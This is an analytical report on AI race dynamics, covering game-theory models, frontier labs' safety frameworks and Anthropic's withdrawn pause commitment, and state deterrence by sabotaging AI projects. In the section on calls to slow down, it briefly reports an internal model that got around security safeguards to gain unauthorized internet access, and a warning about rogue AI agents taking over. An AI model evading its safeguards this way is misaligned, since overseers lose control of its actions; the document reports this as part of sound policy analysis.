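### Why careful competitors loosen their limits

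Much of this work goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build artificial intelligence first. A team that takes more precautions is less likely to cause a catastrophe but also less likely to win. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the model shows how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. But each team chooses its level of precaution only once, so the model can explain why a team skimps on safety from the beginning but not why a careful team would become reckless after falling behind.

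In the 2016 model, only the winning team's precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that all competitors use what they build, and that the least restrained one sets the level of danger for everyone. A competitor with stricter limits than its rival can then improve its chance of winning by loosening them to the rival's level, without making a catastrophe more likely. In any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all competitors have the same limits, and only the most reckless competitor's preferences determine which limits can last.

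The careful competitor therefore has a reason to match its rival's risks but not to exceed them. This weakens the case that restraint makes a competitor more dangerous than its rival, but it also means restraint gives little protection.

The shared level of danger can be high even if nobody cares much about winning. Let N be the number of competitors and π the value of winning to the most reckless one, as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Let α measure how strongly looser limits improve a competitor's chance of winning. If risk rises in proportion to how loose the limits are, and the technology can be dangerous enough, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

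1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)].

With two competitors and π = 0.1, the probability is about 7 per cent when α is 3 and 42 per cent when α is 30. With five competitors, the probabilities fall to about 4 and 32 per cent, because loosening the limits slightly is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

In Polborn's model, every competitor will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large enough gain. His historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who heard in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off the oceans. Compton recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. He later said he would stop the project if the probability were above roughly three in a million. The calculated figure came out slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". Compton's refusal had sounded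 absolute, but it had become a risk limit that was conveniently just above the calculated figure.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors than Polborn's earlier model. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts the firms towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. In the earlier model, loosening limits takes no resources, whereas here each firm has fewer resources to divide between safety and speed.

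Once there are more than a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects that achieving AGI would do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. In terms of the two-decision example, waiting has a low value because it is dangerous too. So a careful firm might race even if it was never behind.

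In the model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should also slow down. The experiment offers some support, since players were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so. But those players could see what their rival had done in the last round, whereas competing firms would have to believe a commitment.

### A leader that can afford to wait

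The careful competitor does not necessarily fall behind. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

In this model, racing means that both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader advances to a point it has chosen and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. It loses some of its lead by pausing but does not fall behind. The follower races throughout, but this adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, so falling behind makes a firm faster without making it reckless.

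Whether the firms pace depends mainly on the danger. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Pacing then reduces growth to 5 per cent. If the firms start level with safety research, both do better by pacing when racing exposes them to the equivalent of more than a 5 per cent annual chance of disaster. Even then they may not pace, because each might still gain by taking the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing when it is high, and either one in between.

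Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a more capable system in secret, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break the truce. A careful firm could then fall behind, whereas in the version without secrecy it sees its rival speed up and can respond at once.

### What a real red line would change

None of the participants in the experiment held a red line. They could drop safety in any round, and a player who had chosen Safe four times running might have been principled, nervous or copying a rival. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they can change their minds about safety, not how a competitor behaves when it has ruled something out. Participants also risked only their own earnings, whereas a catastrophe with a dangerous technology could harm everyone.

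In Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis, the strategy closest to a red line is always choosing Safe. Two players who follow it earn 59 points each in a nine-round race. But a rival who chooses Unsafe once and then Safe for the rest of the race beats an always-Safe player by half a step. Even in the 90 per cent group, the rival's risk of a setback is only 10 per cent, and it can expect about 99 points. A player who keeps to the fixed limit gives the rival a reason to take a small risk but never takes one itself. Always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three risk levels once players can copy each other's moves.

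Whether a shared catastrophe would restrain a trailing player may depend on how the competitors' risks combine. In the experiment, a player who was sure to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, but if an unsafe move could harm everyone, that player would be at risk too. This should make laggards more cautious if each competitor adds its own risk, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. If the danger depends only on the most reckless competitor, as Polborn assumes, a laggard can take as much risk as the leader without adding any danger, so the shared catastrophe does little to restrain it.

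A better experiment would make some players choose Safe for the first five rounds, put others equally far behind by chance, and then let both groups choose freely. If the first group took more risks, the earlier restraint would itself have mattered. If both groups took the same risks, only being behind would have mattered. But this experiment would still test only a temporary limit. A competitor under a permanent limit cannot respond to falling behind by taking the risks it rules out, unless it breaks the limit. Otherwise, it can accept defeat or do something the limit does not cover, such as sabotaging the leader.

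## The AI laboratories: safety commitments among developers who keep racing

A competitor whose safety limit puts it behind can accept defeat or rewrite the limit. The companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called laboratories, have rewritten theirs. They warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, publish rules about when they would delay or stop work, and keep competing to build it. Anthropic is the main case here because its founders entered the race to make it safer. It also promised to pause under certain conditions and later withdrew the promise.

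### Joining a race to make it safer

Anthropic's chief executive restated the company's founding argument in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He says a company that did these things well could make the whole industry safer, because others would copy its methods and would have to match its practices to attract staff. He calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

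Amodei concedes that there is "a real tension". A leading company has more influence over the others, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

Some invented figures show how much depends on that tension. Suppose that if a careful laboratory stays out, a rival will build powerful AI with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the careful laboratory joins, it has an even chance of leading. The risk is 10 per cent if it leads and 35 per cent if the rival does, since the rival now has a competitor to beat. The total is

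0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 35% = 22.5%,

so joining reduces the risk by 7.5 percentage points. But the careful laboratory will probably hurry too. If racing raises the two risks to 20 and 45 per cent, the total is 32.5 per cent and joining has made things worse.

Whether joining helps also depends on the laboratory's chance of leading, which must be more than 20 per cent with the lower pair of risks and more than 60 per cent with the higher pair. A laboratory that joined for safety therefore has a reason to compete for first place, which is likely to make everyone hurry more. The Race to the Top could offset this. With the higher pair of risks and an even chance of leading, joining would help again if the laboratory's example brought the rival's risk down from 45 to below 40 per cent.

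As in earlier examples, the value of waiting is low because waiting is dangerous. But this argument also depends on how careful the laboratory thinks it is, so confidence in its own restraint can persuade it to race. If it considered itself as dangerous as its rival, it would expect a 35 per cent risk from joining and would stay out. With the lower pair of risks, it should join only if it believes the risk under its own leadership is below 25 per cent.

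### When every laboratory trusts itself most

The rival may reason in the same way. Suppose two laboratories each believe that the risk is 10 per cent if they lead and 35 per cent if the other does. Each expects a risk of 22.5 per cent if it joins, so both join. If each is as dangerous as the other believes, their attempts to reduce the risk have raised it to 35 per cent, whoever leads, from the 30 per cent it would have been if only one had entered. If both are as safe as they think they are, the risk is only 10 per cent, but then neither needed to join to protect the world from the other.

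The argument for joining is easier to accept once a race is under way. A third laboratory that stays out faces a 35 per cent risk, because the other two are already competing. If it has a one-in-three chance of leading and trusts itself as much as they trust themselves, it expects joining to lower the risk to about 27 per cent. A fifth laboratory with a one-in-five chance would expect to lower it to 30 per cent. Each newcomer can believe that it reduces the risk, provided its entry doesn't make the others speed up much. Those already racing can use the same reasoning to justify staying in.

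An agreement to slow down avoids this problem because each laboratory only has to believe that the others will slow down too, and the laboratories do not have to settle which of them is the most careful.

### What would stop each laboratory

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks require safeguards, delay or a halt. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its laboratory Google DeepMind.

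| Developer | What requires a delay or halt | How rivals can change the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lack of a strong safety case for a "highly capable" model | The duty to delay applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety cases |
| OpenAI | A model at the "Critical" level halts development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards; a "High" model needs safeguards before release | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones, but must stay more protective than the rival |
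| Google | Inadequate safeguards block outside release, and sometimes high-risk internal use; only inadequate security can block further development | If similar models have few safeguards, Google can count its own release as adding little risk |

Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level covers new biological or chemical threats, attacks on well-protected computer systems, and AI that improves itself without human researchers.

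Of the three rules, only OpenAI's halts development whatever rivals are doing, at least at first. But OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt, and its chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. An internal safety group gives advice but cannot block that decision. Under the clause about rivals, OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it confirms that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones, judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announces it publicly.

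Google's rules are looser about development. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, but not before Google uses it internally or develops it further. Google can meet even the security requirement by matching the protection that others give to similar models. It explains that some precautions would protect society only if all relevant organisations took them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the Frontier Risk newsletter, describes the framework as improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

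*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also covers Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it would stop developing a model at its highest risk level, but it counted only catastrophes that the model would "uniquely enable". Meta's model could therefore fall below the threshold if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one. xAI's 2025 framework concentrated on numerical targets for deployed models, such as a maximum rate of answering dangerous requests.

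Few of these rules are red lines in the strict sense, since most depend on what rivals do and the companies can revise all of them. Polborn's model, in which the least careful competitor determines the danger everyone faces, predicts that careful competitors will loosen their limits to match. Google's clause comes close to allowing this, while OpenAI's allows slightly less because it requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain better than the rival's.

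### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI summarises the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, readers argue over whether Anthropic had promised to pause alone. One thinks it would be odd to assume that a promise to delay "if needed" had an unstated exception for when rivals did not pause. Anthropic now describes the earlier policy as a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable "without regard to" whether other developers did the same.

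Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

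Anthropic acknowledged that no developer had yet paused alone in this way. The company withdrew the promise because it expected that keeping it would become a disadvantage, before it had found out how large the disadvantage would be.

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for safety, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

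This leaves out a close race against a careless rival, where a delay might matter most, and cases where Anthropic can't tell how close or careful its rivals are. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and explain what it has done to encourage regulation.

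The change weakens the founding argument as well as the promise. In the example, joining the race made sense only while the careful laboratory's own risk stayed below 25 per cent. If a laboratory loosens its limits whenever a rival does, its risk may rise above that figure. Anthropic would reply that a promise to pause is worth little if keeping it lets a worse developer take the lead.

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, describes how the remaining duty might work in a hypothetical case. Anthropic has a two-month lead and finds that its arguments for its model's safety have failed. The policy requires it to delay, but the company is losing perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, which would total about $120 billion over the full two months. The post predicts that Anthropic would look for the cheapest available fix before it stopped any training. The figures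 are speculative, but a self-imposed limit would have to withstand this kind of pressure.

### OpenAI's Critical model

OpenAI's halt rule was tested in August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026), the company paused some internal work on its Astra model and delayed the model's wider release because it was much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published later that month, also cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

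On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the same announcement, OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for the model's release. The rule had contributed to a partial pause of a few weeks, but it did not keep the model off the market for long.

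OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. This is a rough estimate of the "alignment tax" that race models usually assume. If the overhead applied to all of a laboratory's computing, the same machines would do about 83 per cent as much other work. A rival that skipped the monitoring would gain an advantage, but the laboratory that kept it could offset this with a fifth more computing power.

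### The calls to slow down

According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 AI workers had already asked the US government to help pace AI development, in a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The laboratories' leaders went further on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down and warning that a rogue AI agent might be able to take over the internet within as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours. Musk had not joined earlier calls of this kind.

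Under Amodei's plan, laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little advantage, as quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

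He also argued that if the democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects with no such restraint would pull ahead. Anthropic's policy applies the same reasoning to companies, since a developer delays only for as long as it can stay in front. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports part of this, because its leader can pause without falling behind. The model is less useful to laboratories that do not know how large their lead is.

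David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their favour. Berkowitz also suggests the companies acted out of self-interest, to avoid a harsher crackdown.

Both companies then did some of what they had proposed. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. In November, OpenAI began a trial with four organisations, including METR, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training,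 urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain a trained model, and was not responding to any particular incident. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work that advances the frontier to projects including alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

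Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. If a laboratory produced a new frontier model every six months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 8 per cent. If AI research sped up and a new model came every six weeks, the same wait could lengthen the cycle by a third.

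Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits, revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's waiting period limits how soon a company can use a model to build the next one, but not how capable the models may eventually become. Amodei wants legislation to cover the speed of self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier AI development, along with risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators.

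The November delay at least partly answered Sacks's challenge. It came after the midterm elections, so it is hard to explain as campaign publicity. But six weeks is short, and the company that chose the delay also decides when it ends.

### The charge against Anthropic

Twelve days before Amodei's essay, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also point to the withdrawn promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all want the same thing from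 Anthropic.

Amodei responds to the charge in his essay, denying that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. He rejects a full pause, arguing that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

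In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also run its Race to the Top, and that it draws others into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks getting others to adopt them would not justify much extra speed. He also argues that a company has less need to lead if it can still influence the others from second place, as Amodei concedes it can.

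This is a strong objection to competing for first place, but a weaker one to taking part in the race at all. A laboratory in second place still needs capable models for its rivals to consider its safety methods relevant. No one knows how far behind it could fall before they stopped paying attention.

There is some evidence that other companies pay attention to what Anthropic does. Eleven published frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that two of its types of safety report parallel Anthropic's. The outside evaluators are a more recent example. But a company can copy a framework without copying its strictest promise. OpenAI already had its clause about careless rivals in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic, the more careful company, moved towards the others by giving up its unconditional commitment.

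### Did caution make anyone faster?

Caution has clearly slowed some releases and some training. In 2026, OpenAI delayed Astra and Anthropic delayed its next model. Anthropic also restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI (2026) describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause two months earlier. The delays do not closely match the companies' promises. Anthropic delayed training in November without saying that its policy required it, while OpenAI, which had a written rule about halting development, paused only some of its work on Astra.

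The weakened commitments suggest the opposite. Anthropic said openly that it changed its policy because of what competitors might do, which resembles the experiment where players tended to answer an unsafe move with one of their own. But this shows only that a careful company loosened its limits in response to less careful ones, not that it took greater risks than they did.

Less restrained laboratories have not always been faster, either. Musk's company had stayed out of the earlier calls for a slowdown, yet he said in November that its unreleased Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. This one comparison cannot show that restraint helped Anthropic, because the companies also differ in money, computing power and staff.

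Both careful and careless laboratories have a financial reason to hurry. ABC News describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards stock market listings that could break records, although OpenAI has postponed its listing beyond 2026, partly to concentrate on safety. A company preparing to list would want to release better models quickly even if its founders had never worried about catastrophe.

The effect of talent on a company's speed is harder to separate from that of caution. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of its responsible practices. If he is right, a reputation for restraint has made the company faster by helping it hire good researchers. This effect would come from recruitment, not from fear of falling behind. The same researchers might also slow the company down by insisting on safety work or by leaving, as one did in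 September with a public warning about the dangers of AI.

The 2023 promise could in theory have made Anthropic hurry in another way. A laboratory that expects to stop at some dangerous threshold has a reason to build a lead first, so that it can pause without falling behind. If it expects safety work to take two months, it will want a lead of more than two months. The current policy gives Anthropic a similar reason, because it can carry out a full delay only if its lead lasts long enough. Among the laboratories, this is the closest case to a self-imposed limit causing earlier escalation.

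Nothing Anthropic has published shows that it sped up for this reason, and Amodei's denial that he favours rushing counts against the idea. Better evidence would be internal plans in which staff argued for faster training so that the company could pause later. It would also help to know whether Anthropic raced less hard after February 2026, when it no longer had to expect an unconditional halt. Outsiders cannot easily judge this from its model release dates, because AI tools were speeding up work at every laboratory over the same months.

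## States and advanced AI: when an intolerable outcome invites early sabotage

A government that fears losing the AI race can try to sabotage the leader's project, an option that law-abiding companies lack. Its red line is an outcome it finds intolerable, not a limit it imposes on itself. If it expects a rival's success to end its independence, it may attack early even if it dreads war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

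*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no major power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence alone. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI itself might. Other states would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

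A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects and then sabotage them covertly, for example by degrading training runs. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the rival a chance to back down. The main trigger would be AI research and development carried out entirely by AI systems, which *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion.

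This argument assumes that states can observe and sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a developer in a race would rather spend on its models.

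Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to be stable because a state that knows its bid for dominance would be sabotaged has little reason to make one. They hope the standoff would also lead to inspections, since rivals would want better information than spying provides. To keep small attacks from turning into wars, they suggest that states discuss the order of escalation in advance and build data centres away from cities.

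The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because in the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, whereas with advanced AI each side threatens to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and liken their idea to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But a state that threatens to strike first must decide when to do so.

### A closing window

Suppose a state can sabotage a rival's project now, with a 70 per cent chance of success, or later, when better security will have cut that to 20 per cent. Sabotage at either time carries a 10 per cent risk of a war in which the state would lose 400, whether or not the sabotage works. The table shows the expected losses for a state that would lose 100 from the rival's breakthrough and for one that would lose 50.

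| Choice | Chance of a breakthrough | Expected loss if a breakthrough costs 100 | Expected loss if a breakthrough costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage now | 30% | 30 + 40 = 70 | 15 + 40 = 55 |
| Sabotage later | 80% | 80 + 40 = 120 | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Never sabotage | 100% | 100 | 50 |

Both states fear war equally, but the first tolerates less, so it sabotages the AI project now while the second leaves it alone.

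Sabotage is worthwhile now if a state would lose more than about 57 from a breakthrough, but later only if it would lose more than 200. A state whose loss lies between these figures therefore has reason to act early but not to act later. Doubt about whether the project will succeed makes a state more willing to hold off. If the first state thought the project had only an even chance of producing a breakthrough, its expected loss from doing nothing would fall to 50, and it would leave the project alone too.

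A self-imposed limit can also make a state attack earlier. Suppose a state could bomb the data centres later, with a 95 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent risk of war. If a breakthrough is a loss of 100 and war a loss of 400, the expected loss from bombing would be 5 + 60 = 65, so a state willing to bomb would wait. A state that had ruled out bombing would have only covert sabotage left and would use it now. It would act earlier than the less restrained state, but with less risk of war.

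### Osirak, 1981

Israel's preventive strike on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad fits this pattern. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before Iraq had started it up. Israel's government regarded an Iraqi atomic bomb as intolerable. When it announced the strike, it said that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and that no Israeli government could have ordered that. If this was the real reason for the timing, a limit on harming civilians made Israel strike sooner.

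The announcement was also meant to justify the attack to a hostile world, so it is not conclusive. Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election three weeks later and feared that his opponent would not act. That would have ended the chance to attack as surely as the danger of fallout would have.

The strike probably spurred Iraq on as well as slowing it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. The "70 per cent chance of success" in the example would therefore have to be the chance that the target is destroyed and the rival doesn't start again in secret.

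The strike also failed to deter Syria. Schram (2020) recounts in *When Deterrence Fails* that Syria knew about the strike and still built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 after a cyberattack had disabled Syrian air defences.

### How better sabotage can backfire

Schram uses "hassling" to mean limited operations that set back a rising rival without a full war. In his model, the rising state chooses how much to invest in something that will make it stronger, such as a nuclear programme. The other state can accept the investment, hassle, or go to war before the investment takes effect. Only the other state knows how good it is at hassling. A skilled state will tolerate a larger investment before going to war, because it can undo more of the damage with little effort. The rising state therefore has to guess how much it can invest without provoking a war.

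In one of Schram's examples, there is an 80 per cent chance that the other state is the more skilled type and a 20 per cent chance that it is the less skilled type. The rising state can make a cautious investment, which neither type would go to war over, or a bold one, which the less skilled type would fight to stop. Both types then publicly improve at hassling, the more skilled type by much more. With a prize worth 1, the payoffs before and after this improvement are as follows.

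| | Rising state's payoff, cautious investment | Rising state's payoff, bold investment | Chance of war, given its choice | Skilled type's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.395 | 0.36 | 0% | 0.45 |
| After the improvement | 0.17 | 0.24 | 20% | 0.40 |

Better hassling makes the rising state bolder because the skilled type would now destroy so much of a cautious investment that caution has little benefit. The less skilled type doesn't gain either, since its payoff stays at 0.40.

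Better hassling can also backfire by making a state more predictable. If the two types become more alike, the rising state has less reason to hold back out of fear that it faces the type that would go to war sooner. In another example, no war occurs before or after the improvement, but the rising state invests about 12 per cent more and the skilled type's payoff falls from 0.525 to 0.475. Schram proves that, in his model, these are the only two ways better hassling can hurt the state that gains it. It can also help, for instance if sabotage becomes so easy and reliable that rivals stop investing.

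Schram's main case is again Iraq. In 1998, after Iraq turned away weapons inspectors, the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days. Saddam Hussein later told an FBI interviewer that he could have absorbed another such strike, and that letting inspectors expose Iraq's weaknesses to Iran was the greater danger. Schram infers that American skill at limited strikes encouraged Saddam to keep the inspectors out, which ended in the 2003 invasion. But the interview supports fear of Iran as an explanation at least as well, and Schram accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had been worse at such strikes.

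The model does not address AI specifically, but it suggests a problem for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A government that demonstrated its ability to sabotage AI projects might prompt its rival to build more of them, or larger ones.

### Would the threat work?

Even a state that is very capable of sabotage has to know when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge it.

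Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit lies. But everyone would notice if a cyberattack took down a power grid, while it is much easier to miss a rise in the share of research that machines do, or to see one that isn't happening.

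Inspections would help, though MIRI finds the argument for them circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. AI developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model after an attack. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other and carried on more slowly.

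Threatening to delay a rival's project may not deter it much. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make the rival spend money on protection and avoid the riskiest methods. On that account, MAIM would only slow a determined rival, which is less than they claim for it elsewhere. MIRI argues that to stop such a rival, states would probably have to threaten wider punishment, with a higher risk of war.

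Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that the threat is credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also quotes a warning he wrote earlier with two RAND colleagues about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without their proposal. The temptation to attack doesn't depend on a doctrine, as they say, but a government that announces it will strike first gives its rival a further reason to hide its work or speed it up.

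Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely the whole argument is to hold, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk world war. Multiplying these personal judgements gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen, even though he considers each step likely if the previous ones occur.

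Burdette and Demelash of RAND examine open attack more generally in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but find a preventive attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival's. The state that strikes first might therefore be the leader, which could find losing its lead as intolerable as a laggard finds defeat.

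Drawing on the same RAND findings, Clark (2025) warns in *Import AI 430* that people who advise governments on AI may make an attack more likely if they persuade leaders that AI will be enormously powerful.

### Protecting the projects

Making AI projects harder to attack could also be dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend on missile threats alone. Hendrycks and Khoja accordingly advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers this standoff to an American race should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, since rivals who can still use cyberattacks are less likely to turn to bombs.

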